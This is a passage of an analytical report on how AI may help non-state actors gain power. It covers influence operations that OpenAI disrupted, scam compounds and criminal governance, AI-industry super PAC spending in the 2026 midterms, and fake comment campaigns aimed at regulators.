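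According to 24 Chasa, OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the centre, since their internal reports discussed salaries, hiring and dismissals. Those internal reports are unusually good evidence of who managed the organisation, but it is unclear from them what the operators hoped to gain from research on the Indian diaspora. The operators may have wanted a respectable institution to use later, or one that could collect information from the experts its staff interviewed.

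The centre was part of a wider operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark", after the invented manager. The other parts were cruder. The operators said they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators also circulated forged audio recordings in Ecuador and Bolivia.

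The Iranian operation, which OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines", used invented journalists to get articles into real publications. One of them was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer. The Straits Times reported that Instagram's information showed his account was based in Iran, which an editor might have noticed by checking.

Between July 2025 and October 2026, seven such personas placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Human freelancers could easily have written that many without AI, since it is fewer than seven articles a month, or about one per persona. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft emails to editors, so it probably helped mainly by making the English fluent and the pitches convincing. They also used it to write social media comments in English and Persian, which, according to CNA, typically received fewer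 than 100 likes, views or replies, many from the operation's own accounts.

KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns that placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which finding an audience cost far more than writing the message. A fake journalist can reach an outlet's readers if an editor accepts the article. But nobody has published figures for how many people read the Iranian articles or changed their minds because of them.

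### Why Dark Clark reached category 5

OpenAI rates these operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | What investigators look for | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activity on one platform, with no sign of wider spread | Posts on X falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised |
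| 2 | Activity on several platforms, with no sign that real people spread it | An Iranian operation that wrote articles and comments with ChatGPT |
| 3 | Activity on several platforms, with some spread among real audiences | The International Burke Institute (low end) and Rybar (top end) |
| 4 | Publication or coverage in established media | The Bogus Bylines articles |
| 5 | A public response from politicians or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
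| 6 | A policy response, a call for violence or another concrete action | None |

The events in Peru show how an operation can move up the scale. A Peruvian outlet called Extra reported that one school had held an event featuring Bandera. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested that Poland deny entry to people who had professed support for Bandera. If Poland had done so because of the story, Dark Clark might have reached category 6.

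CNA reports that politicians in several countries commented publicly on the operation's material. The known responses concerned the forged messages and recordings, not the Social Research Center's articles. The centre was the most elaborate front organisation that OpenAI had disrupted, but its 60 articles may have had very few readers. The category 5 rating applies to the whole operation, so it is weak evidence of the centre's own influence.

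The rating also does not show that Dark Clark changed the Polish politician's mind. As a far-right politician, he could easily have held this view of Bandera's admirers already, and the story may only have given him an occasion to express it. Bachrach and Baratz's warning about anticipated reactions applies here.

Differences between categories don't measure differences in influence either. One politician's comment can lift an operation to category 5, while Rybar, with 1.4 million Telegram subscribers, stays in category 3. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but not those that can succeed without wide exposure, such as the service Anthropic found. An operator who slowly befriended 500 undecided voters in one constituency might never get past category 2.

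The ratings have risen since OpenAI's first report of this kind in May 2024, when no operation was rated above category 2, according to The Decoder. Operators may have become more effective, or OpenAI may have become better at tracing what happens after a post appears. There are too few published cases to tell which. Better AI does not obviously explain the highest rating, because Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes made up a minority of their work.

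Nimmo, who devised the scale, is now OpenAI's principal investigator, according to CyberScoop, and leads the investigations that use it. His experience probably makes the ratings more consistent. But outsiders cannot read the banned accounts' conversations, so the ratings are hard for them to check.

### Exaggerated results

Influence contractors have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and secrecy makes this easier. An ordinary advertiser can ask customers where they heard about the product, but a client who pays for a hidden campaign cannot openly ask people what persuaded them, and may have to trust the operator's own report.

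In the October 2026 cases, Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The Iranian operators measured their impact on social media with what OpenAI called a deceptive calculation.

This is also a problem for investigators, because the same internal reports are an important source of evidence. OpenAI therefore looked for news stories, fact-checks and official denials that matched the operators' claims. The table draws on accounts of OpenAI's findings from KJZZ, Lautman, 24 Chasa and Glavcom's Ukrainian news article *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*.

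| What Dark Clark's operators claimed | Outside evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Forged emails led Peruvian schools to hold events featuring Bandera | A Peruvian outlet reported one event | How many schools took part |
| Forged emails led schools in Ecuador to hold a ceremony of loyalty to the president and to Erik Prince, former head of the military contractor Blackwater | Matching media reports and a denial from the education ministry | How many schools obeyed the emails |
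| A forged recording in Bolivia warned of a state of emergency and water cuts in La Paz | The government denied the claim | How many people believed it |
| They were behind a false story about luxury collars for Argentine President Javier Milei's dogs, and anti-Milei graffiti | Others had already linked both to Politology, the Russian influence network | Whether the operators belonged to Politology or claimed its work |

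A matching news story confirms that an event happened, but not that the operators caused it. Someone looking for incidents to take credit for would naturally choose ones already in the news. The operators' account of Peru is more convincing than a bare claim because it describes the forged address, the emails, and photographs that schools sent back. Their claims about Argentina are much weaker evidence that they did anything themselves.

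Exaggeration can also make an operation easier to catch. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian operators had used AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this helped expose them. OpenAI would have had much less material to examine if the operators had written their reports themselves.

### Operations that nobody caught

Case reports leave out operations that nobody noticed, but researchers could in principle estimate how many there are from the overlap between two companies' findings. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose that an AI developer finds 20 operations, a platform finds 15, and five are on both lists. The platform found a quarter of the developer's cases, so if the two searched independently, its 15 cases should be about a quarter of the total. That gives

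20 × 15 / 5 = 60

operations, of which the companies have found 30 between them.

These numbers are invented, and companies do not search independently. Meta acted on the International Burke Institute after receiving information from OpenAI, and shared tips like this increase the overlap. If four of the five shared cases came from tips, the platform found only 11 operations by itself, one of which was also on the developer's list. The estimate then rises to

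20 × 11 / 1 = 220.

An estimate based on a single shared case is extremely unreliable, and the method leaves out operations that neither company could have seen. Still, the example shows why agreement between companies' reports doesn't mean they have found most of the operations.

Test purchases avoid part of this problem. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, buy fake engagement for their own posts and record how much of it platforms remove. They know every fake like they bought, so they can measure what the platforms miss. In their sixth annual test, they found that such services were still widely available. But a test of cheap likes on non-political posts is weak evidence of how often companies would catch a patient operator or a front organisation with honest employees.

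A firm more careful than the operators of the International Burke Institute and Dark Clark could run its own AI model, recruit experts who agree to take part, and try to influence a local planning decision that no journalist is covering.

### Unproven links to governments

Even when a firm is known to work for a government, that government may not have ordered a particular campaign. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the June 2026 campaign against American data centres to an unnamed Chinese technology company with several contracts with regional governments. One of those governments may have commissioned the campaign, but the company could also have been working for a private client or trying to win more government contracts by showing what it could do.

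Investigators often look at whose interests a campaign serves to work out who is behind it. Anthropic thought the narratives in its influence-as-a-service case were consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm a link to any state. Private actors can want the same things as governments. For example, articles praising the business environment in the United Arab Emirates would benefit the Emirati government, a property developer in Dubai, or a consultancy that helps companies move there.

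Payment records can help investigators trace an influence firm's funding and its use of AI. Lautman describes leaked documents according to which two Russian companies allegedly hid the foreign intelligence service's role in funding Politology. A separate investigation found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in the name of a man who coordinated Politology's activities in the Central African Republic. The invoices are good evidence that Politology used AI, but nobody has connected the subscriptions to Dark Clark.

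## Case reports on criminal and extremist groups

Some criminal groups make decisions themselves, at least in the places they control, rather than trying to sway other people's decisions as influence firms do. A gang might decide who may sell drugs on a street, charge the shops a monthly fee and punish a burglar the police never caught.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Research Brief on Transnational Organized Crime* (2026) uses the term "criminal governance" for a group's capacity to set and enforce its own rules in place of the state's. Such governance is already close to lasting control, the last of the five steps of influence. AI could help a group gain this capacity by increasing its income from fraud, helping it recruit, or making its threats more effective. But AI could also bring the group money and publicity without giving it any control over how people live.

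### How criminal groups govern

Criminal groups govern through a mixture of fear and consent. In surveys of 18 Latin American countries in 2020, about one in three people said a criminal or armed group was present where they lived. When asked what such groups did there, 33% said the groups used violence against people, but 15% said they controlled theft and improved security, and 12% said they maintained order.

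The most extreme case is Haiti, where gangs controlled about 85% of the capital in 2024, along with ports and border crossings. But criminal governance also exists in rich countries. Swedish gangs divide up neighbourhoods, influence local decisions and frighten residents out of testifying.

Outsiders can easily miss this kind of power. A group that has beaten its rivals may suppress violence in its territory, so police statistics can make a neighbourhood look safe even when its residents know that a gang firmly controls it.

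UNODC places criminal groups on a scale between governance and trade. Governance-oriented groups want to dominate a territory or a market, and they rely on hierarchy and a violent reputation. Trade-oriented groups want profitable transactions, have looser structures and may not have a name. Online fraud suits the second type, because a scammer can defraud someone on another continent without controlling any territory. AI could therefore make crime much more profitable without giving criminals more power over communities.

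UNODC's chapter on criminal governance discusses places including Haiti, Ecuador, Mexico, Italy and Sweden, and does not mention AI. The groups it describes gained control through guns, extortion, corruption and useful services. Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital, now an international drug trafficking organisation, began in prison by supplying goods to inmates and supporting their families, which it paid for with membership fees. These cases show that criminal groups can govern without AI, though they don't rule out a role for it.

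### From fraud income to local control

The most plausible link between AI and criminal governance is in Southeast Asia's scam centres. These are compounds where workers defraud people online through fake romances and investments, and many are in Cambodia and Myanmar. Some of the workers are there willingly, while others were trafficked and are forced to work.

If AI makes the scams more profitable, the operators have more money for the bribes and armed protection that let them keep running the compounds. The later steps in this process are well documented. UNODC reports that criminal income gives groups leverage over local institutions, and that ethnic armed groups and militias protect scam compounds in the Mekong region. Some of these armed groups reportedly own stakes in the business. Seneviratne (2026) reports that observers believe rebel groups use scam centres in Myanmar's "autonomous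 areas" to raise funds. Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) also describes criminal proceeds, violence and corruption as destabilising society.

There is also good evidence that scammers use AI. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), criminals use it to personalise messages, impersonate bank or police staff and write scripts for call centres. Voice chatbots screen large numbers of potential victims before a human takes over. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), Interpol officials said that cheap AI tools were helping scam centres keep operating despite government crackdowns.

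It is unclear how much of the money comes from AI, and whether that extra money buys any extra control. An operator who already pays a militia for protection might keep the additional profit. In the Mekong region, control of territory may also have come first, with the scam industry moving into areas that armed groups already held and the state could not police. In that case, the income could help the groups keep control but would not explain how they got it.

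### What the figures count

Most of the available figures measure either crime in general or discussion of AI. Those in the table come from UNODC (2024), Europol, and *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026), an article on UNODC's July 2026 threat assessment.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $18–37 billion in 2023 | Estimated scam losses in East and Southeast Asia | How much AI added |
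| $88.3–114.1 billion in 2025 | Estimated scam losses in the same regions plus Australia and New Zealand | How much AI added, and how much of the rise comes from covering a larger area |
| An increase of more than 600% | Mentions of deepfakes on online platforms that researchers monitored | How many criminals used deepfakes, and whether they worked |
| An increase of 42% in 2025 | Incidents in which criminals spread malicious software through advertising networks | Whether AI played any part |
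| From 13,842 to 23,593 between the first halves of 2024 and 2025 | Reports of financial sexual extortion received by NCMEC, an American child protection centre | How many cases involved AI-generated images |

According to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), estimated losses at least tripled between 2023 and 2025. But the ranges in the table are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 2.4-fold to 6.3-fold, and the two estimates may not cover the same countries. Estimates of criminals' income also vary. UNICRI (2026), a UN crime research institute, gives figures of about $64 billion in scam revenue worldwide and $43.8 billion in the Mekong region. The worldwide figure is lower than UNODC's estimate of losses for a single region, presumably because the two used different methods or definitions.

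UNODC's lower estimate covers all scams, including those that a person conducted entirely by phone. OECD's *AI-Driven Scam Gangs Cause $88 Billion in Losses Across Asia-Pacific* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the whole estimate to scams that used AI. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

AI's contribution to scam losses depends on how much the scammers would have earned without it, so even a reliable count of scams involving AI would not show how large that contribution was. If 60% of a gang's scams used AI translation, but the gang would otherwise have hired translators and made almost as much money, AI caused far less than 60% of the losses.

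Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* (2026) lists rapid digitalisation, weak governance, limited policing and lax regulation of cryptocurrency as other reasons for the scam industry's growth. According to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, a UNODC official said in April 2025 that the syndicates were spreading to other parts of the world both as a natural expansion and as a hedge against future crackdowns.

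The scam industry still recruits workers, so AI has evidently not replaced them. Koroleva reports that investigators have identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds. Job adverts have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages, whom operators would have little reason to recruit if language models could run these scams by themselves. AI may have made each worker more productive, but if a chatbot finds more promising victims, a compound could even need more people to talk to them.

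To measure AI's contribution, researchers would need to compare something like a compound's income before and after it adopted AI, or the incomes of similar compounds that did and did not use it. Police who seize a compound's accounts might be able to do this. Europol's chapter on fraud gives no count of cases that involved AI, and it describes AI agents as "a developing driver" of crime.

### Propaganda and recruitment

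AI can help a group recruit in languages that its members do not speak. The Star reports, for example, that the online adverts luring people to work in scam centres used to be easy to spot because of their poor quality, and that AI has made the deception more sophisticated. But people who answer these fake job adverts have not joined a cause, so the operators have to keep them in guarded compounds by force.

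An extremist group with few multilingual members could obviously use AI for translation. But its aim is to win believers, and the amount of material it produces does not show whether anyone was persuaded. That evidence would have to come from recruits themselves, for example from court records showing that AI-made material helped persuade someone to join. The persuasion experiments are a poor substitute because they tested ordinary policy questions and small donations, and agreeing to a higher minimum wage is very different from agreeing to commit violence.

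The pro-Russian network NoName057(16) shows that a political group can attract helpers without sophisticated methods. It organises attacks that flood websites with traffic until they stop working. According to Europol, it has attacked 674 public websites and 5,358 private ones. Many of its followers lack technical skills. Police warned more than 1,000 supporters that they could be legally liable. Europol's account of the network does not mention AI.

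Such attacks often have little practical effect. Europol thinks the attacks around the June 2025 NATO summit added to a sense of insecurity and undermined confidence in institutions, but the number of websites attacked does not measure either effect. The network clearly gained publicity, but Europol's account contains no sign that it gained control over any decision.

Extremist communities can also gain great control over individuals. Europol describes The Com as a network of online communities in which violent extremism overlaps with extortion, cyberattacks and the sexual exploitation of children. Offenders manipulate some child victims into harming themselves or others. This is a very serious form of hidden power, since parents and teachers may not know about it. But it is power over particular victims, and the group can exercise it without winning public support or influencing a government.

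Fraud could matter more than propaganda for armed groups with political aims. UNODC notes that some groups known as rebels or terrorists, such as Colombia's Ejército de Liberación Nacional, which is involved in the cocaine trade, have turned to organised crime to fund their political activities. A rebel group that takes a share of a scam compound's profits can benefit from the compound's use of AI without producing AI propaganda itself. The income pays for weapons and wages, which may help the group hold territory whether or not people find its ideas convincing.

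### Intimidation

Intimidation works through fear, so it counts as power even under Bachrach and Baratz's strict definition. AI could make it take less effort. MCAC's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*, an account of Europol's 2025 assessment, describes criminals using AI to impersonate people and blackmail targets. Fortune (2026) reports a UNODC researcher's warning of a "huge jump" in AI-generated sexual images of children, and criminals also use deepfakes for sexual extortion.

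The increase in extortion reports to NCMEC shows how common the underlying crime has become. But the figure covers demands for money from children, who rarely have any influence over public decisions.

A gang could use the same methods on a councillor, threatening to publish a fabricated intimate recording unless she dropped a proposal to close an illegal casino. If she gave in quietly, the proposal would never reach a vote and the public would not know why. Such cases may be underreported, since politicians who give in to blackmail have good reason to keep it secret.

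AI can help a group make threats, but the targets also have to believe that the group will carry them out. UNODC links 20% of the roughly 200 killings of journalists worldwide between 2020 and 2022 to reporting on crime. A journalist who knew one of those killed has reason to take a threat seriously even without a deepfake. In Sweden, residents stay silent partly because of the gangs' physical presence in the neighbourhood, which software cannot provide.

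AI-made threats would therefore probably help a feared group more than an unknown one. A cartel with a reputation for murder could use AI to threaten hundreds of people individually, and each would have reason to worry. If a stranger with no known associates sent the same messages, many recipients might ignore them. Blackmail with fabricated images is an exception, because one person acting alone can publish the images.

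### Access to tools and safety from police

Criminal groups can get AI tools fairly easily. Europol reports that they use commercial services as well as models that other criminals have stripped of safeguards and offer on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. Groups also do not have to develop much themselves. Koroleva reports that a UNODC official compared the Southeast Asian syndicates to a corporate franchise because the same networks sell money laundering, trafficking and data services. This fits the argument that cheap AI spreads capabilities widely, although a tool is of limited use to a group that cannot stay in one place or keep its accounts open.

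Criminal markets are less stable channels than mainstream platforms, and their owners may have to start again within months. Archetyp Market, an online drug market, had more than 600,000 users when police closed it in June 2025. Two other large markets shut down soon afterwards, possibly because their administrators feared arrest and ran off with users' money. According to Europol, criminal markets now close too quickly to attract large numbers of users, and mistrust is widespread.

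Police can also disrupt the supply of fake accounts. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who ran 40,000 SIM cards from about 1,200 devices. Other criminals had used their service to create more than 49 million online accounts. A language model can write messages for all of those accounts, but many platforms require a phone number to open one, and the service supplied those numbers using equipment that police could find and seize.

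The effects of police action do not always last. NoName057(16) became less active after an international operation disrupted its servers in July 2025, but it quickly recovered. Its core members were based in Russia. Europol reports that governments use cybercriminals as proxies and in some cases offer them protection from prosecution. A group protected in this way may have to serve the government's aims, and it is harder to describe as non-state.

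Lack of legitimacy also limits criminal groups. A company can invite a minister to lunch or respond to a consultation under its own name, but a gang that wants a favourable planning rule usually has to bribe someone, threaten someone or hide behind a legal business. Each additional person who knows about the arrangement could expose it. A gang may have some legitimacy among residents of its territory who credit it with keeping order, but rarely among people elsewhere.

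These limits are weakest for groups that already control territory. Scam compound operators under a militia's protection can keep their equipment and staff together while they learn what AI is useful for. Dark web market operators have far less time to learn this, and their customers have little reason to trust them.

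## Public records of political money and mass comments to regulators

Unlike a gang, AI companies and their investors have legal ways to influence rules. They can pay for election adverts, and in the United States anyone can comment on a regulator's proposed rule. Both activities leave public records, because political committees report their finances and agencies keep the comments they receive. These records are good evidence of the spending and the comments, but they often don't show who was behind them and cannot show whether they changed a decision.

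### Which parts of the money are visible

A super PAC may take unlimited donations from people, companies and unions, and spend them on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who its donors are and whom it pays.

Some non-profits, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, do not have to name their donors. They also don't have to disclose how much they have raised until they file an annual tax report, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* If a 501(c)(4) buys adverts in a federal election or gives money to a super PAC, the FEC's records show the payment but not the original donors. Critics call such spending "dark money".

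Shell companies, which do little or no business of their own, can hide who ultimately receives a super PAC's money. If it pays a shell company, which then pays pollsters and advertisers, the super PAC's reports may name only the shell company.

| Route of the money | What the public can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| From a donor to a super PAC | The donor's name and the amount | Who funds the donor, if it is an organisation |
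| From a donor to a 501(c)(4), then to a super PAC | The non-profit's name and the amount it passed on | The original donor |
| From a super PAC to a shell company, then to suppliers | The shell company's name and the amount it received | The suppliers and what each was paid |

Tax reports can show where a group's money went, but often only years later. The Digital First Project presented itself as a non-profit working on technology policy, and congressional committees and the White House quoted its director, Nathan Leamer. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* found that it was not a separate legal entity. Leamer said it was a project of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4). In 2023, American Resolve spent $344,038 of its $399,473 with Targeted Victory, the Republican consultancy that had set it up. The tax reports don't show who gave American Resolve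 the money. Leamer now runs Build American AI, the group whose agencies offered TikTok personalities money to criticise Chinese AI.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks with opposing aims spent most of the AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

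Nearly all of Leading the Future's $125 million came from a few donors. A complaint to the FEC by the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) lists $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from each of its founders, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found from FEC records that Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big, its super PAC for Democratic candidates, and American Mission, its super PAC for Republicans.

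Public First also has a super PAC for each party, but its central organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). Its only publicly known donor in April 2026 was Anthropic, which had given it $20 million on condition that it did not use the money to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to super PACs must therefore have come from undisclosed donors.

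Anthropic's contribution has since grown to $40 million, and Koltai's figures show that Public First Action has given its super PACs about $24.3 million. If Anthropic's condition covers all $40 million, then all of the $24.3 million came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. The condition also does not fully separate Anthropic from the election, because Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for its other work and have more of its other donors' money left for campaigning.

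Leading the Future names all of its donors, but this disclosure has limits. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms. The AI company Perplexity, which is barred from spending money on elections as a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate legal entity. Build American AI, which Leading the Future helps fund, does not name its donors.

Both networks hid their purpose from many viewers by running adverts that did not mention AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found such adverts, funded by Leading the Future, promoting a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs ran them too, praising or criticising Donald Trump depending on the audience.

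The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future chose this approach after it worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. A Republican consultant told the newspaper that the group was trying to help candidates rather than talk about its own issue all the time. Even if that is true, a voter who sees an advert about Trump has little reason to look up who paid for it or to suspect that the sponsor cares mainly about AI laws.

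The makers of AI exert this influence through political spending, which does not depend on AI. Some campaigns did use AI-made adverts, but an oil company could fund a super PAC in the same way. The spending matters to power concentration because the donors want to shape the rules for a technology they control.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports give very different totals for this spending, mainly because they count different things.

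| Who counted | Date and scope | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept, in Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| CNBC, in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* | To 20 October; federal candidates | $34 million by Leading the Future and $39 million by groups wanting stronger safeguards |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | Published 5 November; AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
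| NDTV Profit | After the election; Leading the Future only | At least $54 million |
| Public First, in NDTV Profit | After the election; the group's own figure | More than $63 million |

CNBC's two figures add up to $73 million, although it gives a total of about $78.5 million. The last two rows add up to $117 million, perhaps because, unlike counts limited to congressional races, they include other spending, such as on state elections or running costs. The $180 million in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) is for donations, some of which the groups had not spent.

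By any of these counts, the networks spent much less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election, and less than the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which spent $166 million.

### Two expensive defeats

The networks clashed most directly in June, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

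The side that spent nearly twice as much lost. Leading the Future's adverts may still have reduced Bores's vote by the few points he needed to win, but nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had taken part. His defeat kept an opponent of Leading the Future out of Congress but did not clearly gain the group a supporter, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

The campaign against Bores may have been meant to influence other politicians. The New York Times, quoted in the Campaign Legal Center's complaint, described it as an attempt to make an example of him. If legislators elsewhere decided not to propose AI laws for fear of similar attacks, this would be nondecision-making, and public records would not show which bills they had decided against writing. But the campaign could also have encouraged legislators to propose such laws. Bores told The Intercept that the spending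 had raised the profile of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. NDTV Profit reports that Greg Brockman dropped plans for a second $25 million donation after strong objections from OpenAI employees. Donors, like the leaders in Forethought's coup scenarios, depend on people who can object. In October, the group's only named Democratic funder, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not donate again.

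The network spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race, and its candidate lost in November. According to Stan, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending at more than $4.1 million, possibly because it counted only one of the committees. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the heavily Republican state. The spending may still have narrowed Graham's loss.

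### Win rates and safe seats

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress. When NDTV Profit published its count, 41 of them (85%) had won and two races were undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom ten (59%) won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not mean that its money was more effective.

No published count gives the share of Leading the Future's candidates who were in safe seats, but The Intercept measured the share of its money spent on those seats. According to Bot Mutiny, the group had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, and 31% of that went to competitive races, which leaves 69% for safe seats. Across all AI super PACs, only 5% of direct spending went to contested general election races, because most of the money went to primaries.

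A group can have a high win rate without influencing anyone. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates are in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and the other eight are in even races. On average, 38 of the safe candidates and four of the others would win, for a total of 42 out of 48, even if the group's adverts had no effect. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Leading the Future's.

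Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, called for federal guardrails on AI.

But a donor needs less support to block a bill than to pass one. A bill has to get through both the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, so a few sympathetic legislators could delay or weaken it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Researchers could look for this influence by tracking the legislators' votes and amendments over the next few years.

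### Payments through Delaware companies

Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept found Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. American Mission paid Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid Lantern Production Consultants, for services ranging from advert production to consulting.

In its May 2026 complaint, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that the super PACs were illegally hiding whom they really paid. The sum was then about $10.5 million. Both companies were registered on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any apparent clients outside the network, yet more than 94% of each super PAC's spending went to one of them.

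Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee does not have to list its contractor's suppliers if the contractor is a genuinely separate business. The FEC considered whether the committee and contractor had negotiated as independent parties and whether the contractor expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test. Its evidence is circumstantial, but the matching registration dates would be a strange coincidence for two unrelated businesses.

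Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal, and did not respond to The Intercept. The law is disputed. In 2022, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, partly because they thought a committee had to name the final recipient only if the company in between was merely a conduit. The practice predates AI donors. According to the Campaign Legal Center (2022), the Trump case involved more than $750 million.

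The FEC cannot currently settle the matter. KYUK's *New campaign complaint alleges Petersburg Dan Sullivan is getting undue help* (2026) reports that the commission needs four commissioners to act on a complaint and had only two in September 2026.

Suppliers' names can matter a great deal. In 1996, the Senate candidate Louis "Woody" Jenkins paid for a phone service through another company to hide from the public that his campaign used a firm connected to the white supremacist David Duke. If a super PAC paid a contractor through a shell company to run AI-generated personas, its reports would not show the contractor. There is no public evidence that Think Big or American Mission did this.

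### Fake comments before chatbots

Companies can also try to influence regulators directly. US agencies generally invite comments on proposed rules, and fake comments were a serious problem before chatbots existed.

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of them fake, according to The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* The New York Attorney General's office reported on the fabrication in 2021. Two years later, it fined companies that had helped the telecoms industry with fake comments, some in the names of dead people, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023).

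About four in five comments were fake without the use of modern language models. AI makes such a campaign harder to recognise because it can give every letter its own wording and its own story about a family's heating bill.

The Contrarian says that the industry's campaign was meant to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", and that it worked. The commission did repeal the rules, but it had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived. The comments may only have made it easier to defend a decision the commission already favoured.

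### Southern California's gas appliance rules

The best-known recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, and sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, and the board rejected them 7 to 5.

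The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Lobbying records show that the firm represents the parent company, but not who paid for the emails, and Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about it.

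It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that the company offers AI tools for personalising messages. The district did not conclude that AI had generated the emails either, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, a mistake that either a language model or a badly designed template could have produced.

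### What the named senders said

The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Only five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Some later accounts make this sound more conclusive than it was. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), written by advocates of the rules, correctly says that a majority of those who responded had not submitted the comments, but not that this meant three people out of five. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were probably not typical either, since someone who never wrote to the district might reply in alarm or might delete the enquiry as spam.

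If we assume nothing about the people who did not reply, the check shows only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails were unauthorised. This justifies a proper investigation, but not calling the whole campaign fake. In March 2026, Californian lawmakers asked the state's Attorney General to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

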